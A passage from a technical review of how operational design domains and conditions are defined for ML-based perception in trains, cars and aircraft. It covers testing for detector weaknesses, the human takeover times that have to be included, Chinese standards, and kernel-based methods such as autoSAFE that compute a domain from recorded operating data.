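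The method also found weaknesses in a railway model that an industrial partner had trained, and age was a recurring factor. In one subgroup, which contained about a quarter of the people examined, the estimated error rate was 87%. But Gannamaneni and colleagues had first removed people who appeared small in the image, partly because neither CLIP nor a human can label them reliably and partly because size would have dominated the results. They also considered distant pedestrians less relevant to safety. That may be acceptable for a car in town, but a train at 80 km/h has to detect people who are 17 pixels tall, so a railway would need to test detection of small figures separately.

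Other programs look for groups of failures without a prepared list of properties, by finding images that are similar in a network's internal representation. On the portraits, one of them, Spotlight, found a group with an error rate of 92% but gave no description of it. Another, DOMINO, put 64% of all the missed people in its first group, which is too broad to suggest a cause. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that their own results are easier to act on. But part of their comparison measured overlap with weaknesses defined by the dataset's existing labels, so a method gained little from finding a weakness that the labels don't describe.

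They acknowledge that their search finds weaknesses only along dimensions somebody chose in advance. It can correct a range in the human ODD but cannot add a missing parameter, and missing parameters worry Ryan and McDermid most. A developer could run both kinds of search, inspect the unnamed groups by eye, and add a property to the list whenever they see a pattern.

### Choosing which images to inspect

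Engineers can also concentrate their checks on the conditions they expect to be dangerous. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, weights each condition by the severity of a missed hazard, its exposure, how hard it is to detect, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of the weights of the conditions it meets. Hüger used a language model to generate the list of conditions, then shortened it by hand.

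From 1,000 street images, he selected the 200 with the highest scores. Of these, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of a random selection. Most of that difference follows from how success was defined. An image with a score of zero could not count as a success, and 634 of the 1,000 images scored zero. Only about 37% of a random selection could therefore count, and nearly all of those did. The detector was very small and missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random selection, so almost any method of choosing images would have found failures.

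The image scores can also miss some of the detector's failures, because Hüger used the detector's own output to tag small, crowded or partly hidden pedestrians. If the detector overlooks everyone in a picture, the picture receives none of these tags and may never be selected. Independent labels or a fixed quota of random images would reduce this problem.

His rule is to report, with each result, which conditions have too little data, and it is useful with any selection method. Only two of the 1,000 images were tagged as night and three as glare, so the experiment supports no conclusion about either condition.

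### Changing the conditions around one stop sign

Engineers can search recorded images for conditions in which errors are common, but this doesn't show what causes the errors. For example, errors may be common in dusk images because of the low light or because more people in those images wear dark coats. In a simulator, engineers can test the effect of light by changing it while keeping the coats the same.

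In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five publicly available detectors on images from a simulated car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. The first set of images combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes. A second set of 1,056 scenes used more extreme weather and additional obstacles, such as trees, graffiti and altered signs.

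The researchers set any confidence score below 0.20 to zero, then averaged the five scores. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m, and had to stay at or above 0.75 after that. Fog and a low sun reduced performance the most overall, but several failures occurred in clear weather.

| Simulated scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally stayed above 0.75 |
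|---|---|---|
| Clear day, parked ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | under 14 m |
| Clear day, high sun, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Heavy fog, low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Full cloud and rain, fog, low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |

An ODD that restricted only the weather would allow the first two scenes and exclude the last, where the detectors came closest to the required confidence at the stopping distance. The obstacles differ between scenes, so the table cannot be used to compare the effects of weather and obstruction. The results still give Ryan and McDermid's argument some concrete support, although nobody tested whether people would have read the signs earlier.

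The pass mark is too strict in some scenes and too lenient in others. If four detectors are 90% confident and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the scene fails, even though a car with any of the first four would have seen the sign. The mark is too lenient in the rain scenes because the researchers kept the dry-road stopping distance, although their own formula gives about 51 m on wet asphalt, twice as far. The selected cases also don't show how often the detectors fail overall, and none of the five detectors had been trained specifically for driving.

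Two runs with a real car, in which a person partly hid the sign, produced similar behaviour. At 10 mph, average confidence was high from 28 m to 12 m, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 m, and then recovered. At 25 mph, average confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 m. These runs confirm that such failures happen outside the simulator, but two runs are too few to estimate how often.

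### Disagreement as a warning

Vassilev and colleagues also used the spread of the five detectors' scores as a rough measure of uncertainty. If three detectors score a sign 0.9 and two score it 0, the standard deviation is about 0.44, which marks the scene as worth inspecting. Another method, MC-Dropout, runs one network several times with random parts switched off and compares the outputs.

If all five detectors miss the sign, every score is 0, so the spread is also 0. This happened with the real car at 25 mph. All five detectors were trained on the same image collection, COCO, and may share its gaps. Low disagreement is therefore no evidence that the answer is right, although high disagreement is still a good reason to look at an image. Engineers can catch such cases during testing because they know where the sign is, but nobody has that information in operation.

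### Turning a weakness into a limit

A developer who finds a weakness must still describe it in terms a safety engineer can use. Ryan and McDermid call this translation a substantial challenge and do not solve it. The stop-sign study, for example, gives fog as a percentage of the simulator's scale, but a railway would need the limit in metres of visibility.

If engineers discover that the railway detector misses people in front of narrow vertical stripes, they could search the route for railings and fences and lower the speed there. If instead it fails on a pattern of reflections that nobody can describe, they may have to exclude a larger condition that contains it, such as low sun ahead of the train. If low sun makes up 3% of running time and the detector fails in a tenth of that, the railway gives up 3% of its operation to avoid a problem that affects 0.3%, and adding a radar might be cheaper.

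Retraining can undo this work because the new version of the model may have a different actual domain. Ryan and McDermid warn that a substantial change would require engineers to revise the safety measures and perhaps the system's design. They want developers to limit how far each update moves the domain's boundary, but don't explain how to do this.

An update can lower a model's average miss rate and still introduce new misses, so engineers should examine the new misses separately. For example, if the old version misses 60 of 1,000 people and the new one misses 45, the update may have fixed 40 misses and introduced 25 others. If most of those 25 are workers beside the track, the railway may be better off with the old version, or with a speed limit wherever people are working.

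### Why the written domain stays human-readable

One could reply to Ryan and McDermid that a domain has to be written in human terms whatever the model does, because a regulator cannot judge whether an approval covers a region of a network's internal values, and a dispatcher cannot keep trains out of such a region. Gannamaneni and colleagues add that developers can more easily tell what data to collect when a weakness has a name, such as "dark clothing", than when it is an unnamed group of images.

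This is right for the written document, and Ryan and McDermid's cycle starts from and returns to a human description. But they object to using that description as the only guide to testing. A railway can accept both points by writing its limits in terms of visibility, light and location, and setting them based on where the detector fails.

The system must also recognise the conditions in which it has to stop relying on the detector. Some of these can be measured independently, with a thermometer or a rain gauge, but others, such as the quality of lane markings, have to be assessed by the perception system itself. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that allows hands-off driving only inside its ODD. If its perception software wrongly reports that the conditions are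 met, the driver may let go of the wheel when the car still needs steering. The paper recommends cross-checks between different sensors and a cautious rule for switching the feature on.

Ryan and McDermid also leave open how long a system may stay outside its actual domain before it has to react. Frequent short lapses may be harmful even if a single bad frame is not. Engineers have little common basis for comparing solutions, because detecting operational domains is among the tasks that still need benchmark datasets, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

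## When do the driver, pilot or remote operator belong in the operating conditions?

When the railway detector reaches one of its limits, the driver in the cab or a remote operator watching several trains from a control room often has to step in. In that case, an ODD that lists only weather, light and track is incomplete. For example, fog with 150 m of visibility may be acceptable while the driver is alert and has time to brake, but unacceptable while the driver is filling in a form.

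### How much warning a driver needs

Suppose the detector only sounds an alarm and the driver has to apply the brake. The warning time needed is

T_needed = t_notice + t_aware + t_act

Here t_notice is the time to register the alarm and look up. During t_aware the driver regains awareness of the situation by working out where the train is, what is on the track and whether it is dangerous. The last term, t_act, covers reaching for the brake and waiting for it to take hold. Rearranging the earlier stopping rule gives the time that the detection range R leaves before braking must begin:

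T_left = R / v − v / (2a)

At 40 km/h, with a detector that reports people at 150 m and the usual deceleration of 0.7 m/s², this is 13.5 − 7.9 = 5.6 seconds. The times in the next table are invented for illustration. Its last column gives the highest speed at which the train can still stop within 150 m.

| Who brakes | Notice | Regain awareness | Act | Total | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
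| The train itself | – | – | 2 s | 2 s | 47 km/h |
| Driver watching the track | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s | 4 s | 43 km/h |
| Driver busy with paperwork | 2 s | 6 s | 2 s | 10 s | 33 km/h |
| Remote operator with several trains | 4 s | 10 s | 3 s | 17 s | 25 km/h |

At 40 km/h, the attentive driver can stop in time but the busy one cannot. At 20 km/h, the range leaves 23 seconds, which is enough for everyone in the table. The railway can therefore allow trains to run in this fog only for a stated combination of speed and human readiness.

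Typical times are too optimistic here as well. If the attentive driver's noticing time varied as widely as the reaction times in the German simulators, and the other two terms stayed fixed, the driver would be late for about one alarm in eight.

The time a pilot has to take over depends on the aircraft's position along the approach. The revised LARD approach cone runs from 6 km to 280 m before the runway threshold, distances that an aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers in 86 and 4 seconds. A pilot who needs 10 seconds to take over when the runway detector fails has ample time at the start of the approach but too little in the last 700 m. The operating conditions could allow the pilot to attend to other tasks early in the approach and require eyes outside and hands on the controls near the runway.

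### Adding people and equipment to the domain

The operational design condition (ODC) extends the ODD to include the state of the people and the equipment. Louhichi and Sassi (2023) brought the idea, which they credit to Khastgir (2020), to railways in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*. They argue that a train can be unsafe even inside its ODD, because the system fails to perceive something or because a person misunderstands the system. Their ODC therefore contains the ODD and the capabilities of both the system and the human, meaning the ability of each to form an accurate enough picture of the surroundings, decide correctly and carry out the decision.

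They derive these capabilities from a hazard analysis. Engineers look for ways people could misuse the system within an ODD, considering who is involved, why they might misuse it, how they interact with it and under what conditions. In the fog example, a driver might read a timetable because he believes the detector is monitoring the track. The cause is overconfidence, and an alarm that sounds like several others in the cab makes the hazard worse. The engineers could give the detector a distinct alarm sound and assess the remaining risk. If the risk is acceptable, they record what the driver must be able to do, such as begin effective braking within 5.6 seconds of the alarm. Otherwise, they have to change the system, for instance by having the train brake automatically.

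Louhichi and Sassi also describe a restricted ODC, which changes during the journey. They build it from the ODD and the current capabilities of the system and the person. If a train's camera got dirty or its driver got tired, its restricted ODC would shrink, although its written ODD would stay the same.

Louhichi and Sassi describe a related concept for ships, the "operational envelope", which Rødseth and colleagues proposed in 2021. It pairs each set of conditions with the way the operator and the automation share control. For the train, an entry might read "150 m of visibility, 40 km/h, driver watching the track". Such combined entries are easier to use than separate lists for fog and for drivers, because an engineer can see which combinations are permitted.

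If the system's own capabilities count as operating conditions, the maker could claim that the system always works within the ODC. For example, if "the detector recognises people at 150 m" is a condition, then every missed person lies outside the ODC. It is safer to list the state of the equipment, such as a clean lens, as a condition and to treat the detection range as a performance requirement that the maker must prove the system meets.

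Louhichi and Sassi have not yet tested the concept on a railway. They intend to apply it to Draisy, a French light rural train project, and leave a proper taxonomy of human and system capabilities to future work. Their current taxonomy has only three human headings (recognition, judgement and action), with entries such as distraction and drowsiness but no measurable limits.

### China's standard for operating conditions

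China has written the ODC into a national standard for cars and goods vehicles, GB/T 45312-2025, which took effect on 28 February 2025. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and calls it "not authoritative", the ODC combines the ODD with the state of the vehicle, the passengers and the driver or "fallback user", the person who must take over when the system asks. The standard is recommended, so compliance is voluntary unless another rule requires it.

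The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025, English translation) sets out how to write an entry. Each element needs a name and a clear statement that it is "allowed" or "not allowed", with ranges or degrees where they apply. The system must recognise the element in either case. It must carry on driving if the element is allowed, and either refuse to switch on or respond with a reasonable control strategy if it is not. Developers may also state how elements depend on one another, and a link between fog, speed and the driver's state would go there.

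The system must be able to continuously identify every element listed in the operating conditions. To include the driver's attentiveness, a railway that followed this rule would need something the train can measure, such as the direction of the driver's gaze, and evidence that this measurement predicts a timely response. Gaze alone may not be enough, because drivers can look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

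Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024) also supported the idea in *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System*, which proposed that the ODC replace the ODD and likewise required the ODC's elements to be perceivable. Their main argument concerned the vehicle's internal state, so it supports listing a worn brake more strongly than listing a tired driver.

Another Chinese standard, the recommended *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), requires an active system to respond both when it is about to leave its ODC and after it has left. The mandatory GB 44721-2026 will replace it on 1 July 2027. According to the trade news site TechNode, the new standard is China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, and it covers human-machine interaction, user notices and remote assistance. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* adds that the system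 must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver and that Level 3 systems must monitor whether the user can take over.

### Factors that shape human performance

To decide which human conditions to list, engineers can borrow from human reliability analysis, a method that industries such as energy use to estimate how likely people are to fail at a task. Analysts describe the circumstances through performance shaping factors, including the time available, workload, training, the interface and fatigue. A simple calculation starts from a basic failure probability P₀ and multiplies it by a number for each unfavourable factor:

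P = P₀ · m₁ · m₂ · …

Suppose an attentive driver responds too late to one alarm in 100. If fatigue triples that probability and a second task multiplies it by five, a tired driver doing a second task will respond too late to 15 alarms in 100. These numbers are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the factors act independently, although a tired driver may find a second task especially hard. The product can also exceed 1, so real methods need a correction for severe cases.

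The factors differ in when the railway can check them, and this affects where they belong.

| Factor | Question for the train in fog | When the railway can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Does the range leave enough time at this speed? | Continuously, if the train measures visibility |
| Workload | What else is the driver or operator doing? | Continuously, but only in part |
| Training | Has the driver practised responding to this alarm? | Before the shift |
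| Interface | Can the driver tell this alarm from the others? | During design and after each update |
| Fatigue | How long has the driver been on duty, and how alert is he? | Hours exactly, alertness only from indirect signs |

The driver's available time and workload can change within seconds, so they suit operating conditions that the train monitors. The railway can check drivers' training when it draws up the roster. A confusing interface is a design fault, which the maker should correct instead of listing "driver understands the alarm" as an operating condition.

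Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Autonomy Teams*, apply such factors to remote operators who supervise fleets of Level 4 cars. A Level 4 system is designed to reach a safe state without human help, but the operator may still have to identify an object or propose a path around it. They treat the operator and the driving system as a team and sort the factors into four groups:

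- **organisation and system**, such as staffing, procedures and the design of the vehicle;
- **the individual agent**, such as attention, fatigue and experience;
- **the situation**, such as weather, task complexity and network delay;
- **the team**, such as communication, leadership and a clear division of roles.

They look for a counterpart to each human factor in the machine. Limited attention corresponds to how the vehicle allocates computing resources, and fatigue to worn sensors or a shortage of memory. For experience, they propose "system maturity", which covers the data the system has encountered, its test results and the extent of its certified ODD. This last component could mislead an analyst, because a wide certified ODD does not make a system mature if the model works in only part of it, as in the previous section.

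Correa-Jullian and colleagues draw on research into control rooms in the nuclear, oil and gas, and maritime industries for these proposals, but they measured no operators and give no failure probabilities. They acknowledge that validation is difficult because few projects collect data on remote supervision. The group's earlier paper, *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (2024), applies the same approach to drivers on board and is also exploratory. An engineer can use the two papers as a checklist of what to measure, but they provide no limits for an ODC.

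### One operator and several trains

The number of vehicles per operator is one of the few human conditions that authorities already quantify. Jiangmen, a city in southern China, requires at least one remote safety officer for every three automated vehicles in its tests and pilot services. Shanghai requires one officer per vehicle by default but can approve one officer to supervise up to three, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

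The ratio of vehicles to operators is a poor measure of workload on its own. Suppose an operator supervises three trains, each train raises two alarms an hour, and each alarm takes three minutes to handle. Alarms from two of the trains occupy the operator for 12 minutes an hour, so an alarm from the third finds the operator busy about a fifth of the time. If fog triples the number of alarms on all three trains, that figure rises to about three-fifths. The fog also shortens the detection range, so the operator is harder to reach when the perception system can see less far.

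An operator who is busy for three minutes cannot meet a limit of 5.6 seconds. The train therefore has to stop by itself, and the operator can then decide whether it may continue. Correa-Jullian and colleagues warn that this division of tasks is less clear in traffic. Companies intend remote operators to help in situations that are not safety-critical, but there may be no time to determine whether a situation is critical. It is safer for the ODC to treat any alarm about a person on the track as critical until someone has checked it.

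### What a takeover time has to include

Correa-Jullian and colleagues note that research has concentrated on the reaction times of drivers who share control with a vehicle, and they call for similar studies of remote operators. The simulator studies of train drivers described earlier can't replace such studies, because those drivers were already watching the track. Their reaction times help estimate t_notice for a visible object, but not the time a driver needs to return from another task.

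A takeover experiment should therefore give drivers a realistic second task, interrupt it with an alarm and record more than the first touch of the brake. In fog, a driver might touch the brake after two seconds, see nothing ahead and release it, so a fast reaction can still end in a failed takeover. Researchers also need to count drivers who never respond.

Such experiments have to be large if the railway wants to rely on failures being rare. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one takeover in 100 is late, researchers need about 300 independent takeovers, none of them late. They cannot get these by testing one driver 300 times, because the driver would soon expect every alarm. Testing 100 drivers with three alarms each would be better, though even the third alarm would surprise them less than the first.

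### Whether drivers know the system's limits

A driver who knows that the detector is weak at dusk can watch the track more closely then. Louhichi and Sassi list misunderstanding and overconfidence among the human problems that an ODC must cover, but give no figures on how common they are. China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would require makers to train owners, supply understandable manuals and videos, and disclose the operating conditions truthfully. A maker could meet these duties without people understanding or remembering what they were told.

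A railway could measure that by showing drivers recorded scenes and asking whether the detector would report the person on the track. Suppose it asks about 200 scenes, and the detector fails in 50 of them. A driver who answers correctly for 140 of the 150 successes and 30 of the 50 failures scores 85%, but wrongly trusts the detector in 40% of the scenes where it fails. The railway should report wrong trust and wrong distrust separately, as it does for missed detections and false alarms.

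Drivers also cannot know limits that the developers have not found, and they cannot easily apply a 150 m visibility limit if nothing in the cab measures visibility. Their knowledge can also become outdated. Correa-Jullian and colleagues point out that a software update may change how tasks are divided and which procedures apply, so the railway may need to repeat the training and the test afterwards.

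### Does the longer list protect people or blame them?

An ODC can improve safety by stopping the train from relying on someone who isn't ready. But a manufacturer could add "the driver remains attentive at all times" to the manual and, after a collision, argue that the train was outside its operating conditions. The Tempe crash, in which the operator was looking at her phone, shows why such a requirement is a weak safeguard.

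China's draft law would place much of the responsibility on manufacturers and importers. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, they would have to ensure that the automated function cannot be activated outside its operating conditions. They would also be responsible for any traffic violation that occurred while the function was active, unless they could prove that the violation was unrelated to the function. This provision does not cover compensation after a crash, which follows separate rules. The draft had not become law after its first reading.

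Even a well-monitored condition needs a suitable fallback. If the train detects that the driver is asleep, it has left its ODC, and handing control to the driver would be dangerous. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the Chinese draft standard of February 2026 addresses this problem for Level 3 cars by requiring the system to begin reducing the risk itself if the driver does not respond promptly to a request to take over.

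The railway also controls many of the conditions that a driver would otherwise be held responsible for, including the length of the shift, the other tasks in the cab and the number of trains per operator. One driver's late response to an alarm may have a personal cause, but if alert and trained drivers respond late to one alarm in ten at 40 km/h, the ODC requires a response time that people cannot reliably meet. The railway should then lower the speed or make the train brake automatically.

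## Can the domain be computed from recorded operating data?

In all the methods so far, people set the limits, even when experiments informed their choice. A railway that has run its regional train for a year with a driver in charge has millions of records, each listing the speed, visibility, temperature and other conditions at one moment. Engineers could compute a domain from these records instead. This would help with an older system whose operating conditions nobody documented, or with combinations of conditions that no expert thought of.

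Each record is a state vector, a list of numbers that marks one point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The computer has to draw a boundary around these points.

### Ranges and hulls

The simplest boundary is a box defined by the lowest and highest recorded value of each parameter. Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) found in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* that most earlier work in process engineering bounded the inputs of learned models this way. A box works if the data cover every combination of values, which data from real operation rarely do. Suppose the train recorded 25 °C without snow in July, and −5 °C with 4 cm of snowfall per hour in January. The box then also contains 4 cm of snowfall per hour at 25 °C.

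A convex hull, which in two dimensions has the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points, is tighter and leaves out that impossible corner. But it contains every point on the straight line between any two records, including 2 cm of snowfall per hour at 10 °C, which the train also never encountered. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of points on a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle. Schweidtmann and colleagues conclude that lying inside the hull seems necessary for a model to be valid but is not sufficient.

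With many dimensions, the hull fails in the opposite way and leaves out nearly everything new. Suppose a railway has 1,000 images, each described by 1,000 independent features. The probability that a new image from the same source lies within the recorded range of every feature is (999/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. The hull lies inside those ranges, so the new image is even less likely to fall within it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) supports this with experiments and proofs. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately useless" when there are more dimensions than data points. Camera images easily meet that condition. For example, the first LARD dataset had 12,212 training images, and a single image contains far more values than that.

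### A kernel on every recorded state

Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a boundary that follows the points more closely. Their open-source program, autoSAFE, comes from DLR. It places a kernel, a bell-shaped bump, on each recorded state. The recorded state under a bump is its anchor. For a single parameter, anchor xᵢ gives a state x the value

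αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))

where σᵢ is the kernel's width. The value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. With several parameters, the program divides each squared difference by its own σ² and adds the results. It then combines all the kernels into one score, the affinity:

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

This is the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, so the affinity always lies between 0 and 1. The affinity is not the probability that the state is safe.

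Suppose the train has records at only two speeds, 40 and 50 km/h. On a scale where one unit is 10 km/h, the anchors lie at 0 and 1. With a width of 0.5, the kernels give these values:

| Speed | Position x | Kernel at 40 km/h | Kernel at 50 km/h | Affinity α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 45 km/h | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 55 km/h | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 60 km/h | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

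At 45 km/h, for example, α = 1 − (1 − 0.61)² ≈ 0.85. If the domain includes every state with an affinity of at least 0.5, it runs from about 34 to 56 km/h, which is 6 km/h beyond the recorded speeds on each side. The only basis for this extension is the width of the kernels.

The program calculates the widths from the distances between anchors:

σᵢ² = (κ − λ) · exp(−dᵢ / d̃) + λ, with κ = d̃² · ln N

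Here dᵢ is the distance from anchor i to its nearest neighbour, d̃ is the median of these distances, N is the number of anchors, and λ is a very small minimum. With two anchors one unit apart, σ² ≈ ln 2 · e⁻¹ ≈ 0.255, which gives a width of 0.505, almost the value in the example. An isolated anchor gets a narrow kernel, so one stray run at 70 km/h adds only a narrow band of speeds to the domain. If an anchor's nearest neighbour is three times as far away as the median, its kernel is about 37% as wide as that of an anchor at the median distance.

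### Duplicates, exclusions and the threshold

Before placing any kernels, the program randomly sets some records aside for later and removes duplicates from the rest. A train that runs at a steady 50 km/h for ten seconds and records its state every second produces ten copies of one state. Their kernels would raise the affinity at 60 km/h from 0.14 to 0.77, although the train has not gone any faster. The program therefore divides the space into cells as fine as the resolution of the recordings, keeps one record per cell and stores the number of records separately. A test on a ring-shaped domain measured the overlap with the duplicate-free result as the shared area divided by the total area covered, so 1 means the regions are identical. The overlap was 0.685 with duplicates and 0.936 after they were removed.

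Developers can also list states they know are outside the domain and set a maximum affinity for them. The program finds the listed state whose affinity exceeds the maximum by the most, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats until no listed state exceeds the maximum. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends after finitely many steps.

Suppose the camera mount resonates at 45 km/h and blurs the image, so the maker excludes that speed by capping its affinity at 0.1. If each step halves σ² for one kernel, the program needs six steps to meet the cap, reducing the affinity at 45 km/h from 0.85 to 0.04. With the threshold still at 0.5, the domain is then 38 to 42 km/h and 48 to 52 km/h. Neither a range nor a hull could represent the gap. But the domain also loses 55 km/h, where nothing is wrong, because a kernel shrinks on both sides of its anchor.

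The records held out at the start determine the final threshold. The developer chooses a target for the share of valid states that the domain may wrongly exclude, for example 5%. With 999 held-out records and a 5% target, the threshold is the 50th-lowest affinity among those records. A future valid state then has at most a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, if it comes from the same distribution as the held-out records. A 1% target requires at least 99 held-out records. In tests with targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the computed domains wrongly excluded 0.6–1.1%, 4.9–5.2% and 9.9–10.4% of valid states, respectively.

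A train's successive records are not independent, which weakens this guarantee. If the railway picks held-out records at random, most will come from the same journeys as the anchors and lie within seconds of an anchor. Their affinities will be unusually high, so the threshold will be too strict, and new journeys may fall outside the domain more than 5% of the time. Holding out whole journeys would give a more realistic threshold. In either case, the guarantee limits how many valid states the domain excludes, but not how many invalid states it includes.

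### Tests on shapes with known boundaries

Christensen and colleagues checked the method on artificial domains whose true boundaries they knew, and compared it with several one-class methods, which learn a boundary from examples of valid states alone. A kernel density estimate adds up kernels to estimate how densely the data lie at each point, and a Gaussian mixture describes the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary around the data and may leave a chosen share of the points outside.

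They judged each method by precision, the share of admitted states that belong to the true domain, and recall, the share of the true domain that the method admits. The next table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises both measures over all thresholds, for 1,000 anchors. A perfect method would score 1.

| Method | Square with a corner cut off | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
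|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoSAFE | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| One-class SVM | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The hull does worst where the domain has gaps or bends. For the two discs, about half of the hull is empty space between them. For the ring, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the hull overlapped the true domain slightly better than autoSAFE did (0.898 against 0.892), because the hole makes up only a sixteenth of the full disc. But the states that the hull wrongly included were on average 0.36 units from the true boundary, compared with 0.14 for autoSAFE. A safety engineer would probably prefer many small overshoots at the edge to a few errors deep inside a forbidden region.

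The Gaussian mixture scored higher than autoSAFE on all five shapes, so accuracy is not a reason to choose autoSAFE. Christensen and colleagues don't claim that it estimates density better than existing methods. They stress that anyone can reproduce its result exactly, since shuffling the records changed the affinities by less than 10⁻¹⁴. That is an advantage over methods that start from random values, but an ordinary kernel density estimate doesn't depend on the order of the records either. autoSAFE's built-in treatment of exclusions is more distinctive. The SVM's poor scores on the ring and the banana may be partly due to its settings, which the researchers chose from the training data alone.

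With only five dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, autoSAFE wrongly admitted 86% of the states outside the true domain. This is largely because its combination formula can add up small contributions from many distant anchors to a high score. If 1,000 anchors each contribute only 0.001, the affinity is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, although none of them is close. Thresholds set on held-out data kept out at least 93.6% of outside states in tests that included the same five-dimensional domain, so 0.5 is an unsuitable default.

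The program also does worse when parameters vary together, as speed and visibility do when drivers slow down in fog, because it can stretch a kernel along each parameter's axis but cannot tilt it. With 1,000 anchors, the overlap with the true domain was 0.916 for a narrow band parallel to an axis and 0.744 for the most steeply tilted band. More records improved the result in both cases. Christensen and colleagues prove that the computed region approaches the true domain as the number of records grows, but the proof assumes records spread evenly over the whole domain, which a train following a timetable doesn't produce.

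### Whether to use a simpler boundary

Schweidtmann and colleagues use the hull when the data has no holes or separate clusters. Their program checks for these with persistent homology, a technique that draws growing circles around the data points and records which gaps stay open over a wide range of radii. If it finds any, it trains a one-class SVM instead. For a railway with records from only a few similar summer days, the hull might be adequate and much easier to explain than the SVM.

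Engineers can also write the domain as a union of convex polytopes, shapes with flat sides. Each polytope is a set of linear inequalities, which Christensen and colleagues write as A · x ≤ b. The braking rule from the rail example is curved, but between 40 and 80 km/h a straight line can replace it:

R ≥ 110 + 7.2 · (v − 40)

Here R is the detection range in metres and v is the speed in km/h. At 60 km/h, the line requires 254 m and the exact rule 232 m, so the simplification errs on the safe side. A regulator can check this inequality by hand, which is impossible with hundreds of thousands of kernels. But someone has to set each polytope's boundaries, whereas the kernel method follows irregular data automatically and lets an engineer look up which recorded states contributed most to a score.

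### Two aircraft on a collision course

Christensen and colleagues then applied the method to an aviation problem. The next generation of collision-avoidance systems needs more memory than current avionics offer, so researchers have compressed its decision rules into neural networks. VCAS, a simplified version, advises pilots to climb or descend, and HCAS advises them to turn left or right.

A VCAS state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude (up to 3,000 ft above or below), the pilot's climb or descent rate (up to 3,000 ft per minute), the time until the aircraft are closest (up to 40 seconds) and the previous advice. An HCAS state has seven parameters, including distance, bearing and the speeds of both aircraft. Earlier research had specified the ranges for both systems, so Christensen and colleagues could compare the computed domains with known ones. They used 622,110 recorded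 states for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS.

| System | Share of test states inside the known domain | Precision | Recall, lowest threshold | Recall, threshold 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 0.789 | above 0.999 | 0.633 | 0.558 |
| HCAS | 0.738 | above 0.99 | 0.655 | 0.406 |

Almost every state that the method admitted belonged to the known domain. Admitting all test states would have given a precision of 0.789 for VCAS, so the method improves on that baseline. However, the known domains are fairly easy to stay within because they are plain boxes without forbidden combinations. The method also missed at least a third of each known domain, which Christensen and colleagues attribute to a lack of records from those regions. More data of the same kind would probably not help, because two random subsets of 5,000 VCAS records gave nearly the same precision and overlap as the full set.

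To test a domain with a hole, they excluded VCAS states with a vertical separation of at most 300 ft and at most eight seconds to the closest approach. They then measured how many new states from this hole each method wrongly admitted:

- the convex hull admitted 54.7%;
- autoSAFE admitted 4.2%;
- autoSAFE with a list of known exclusions admitted 0.55%.

The exclusions removed most of the remaining errors, but only because somebody already knew about the hole. This is a convincing test of geometry, but the domain would be strange for a real product because it excludes cases where two aircraft are at nearly the same height and eight seconds apart, which is exactly when pilots need collision avoidance.

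The domain computed from the same records also depends heavily on the method and its threshold. For VCAS, the region from autoSAFE had an overlap of 0.786 with the region from DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, but only 0.250 with one from a kernel density estimate. These figures measure agreement between regions and don't show which one is right.

### What a camera would need

Both aircraft systems take four to seven numbers with clear meanings as input, rather than images, and the same numbers define the domain. A railway would have to choose numbers that describe each image before it could use the method for its detector of people on the track.

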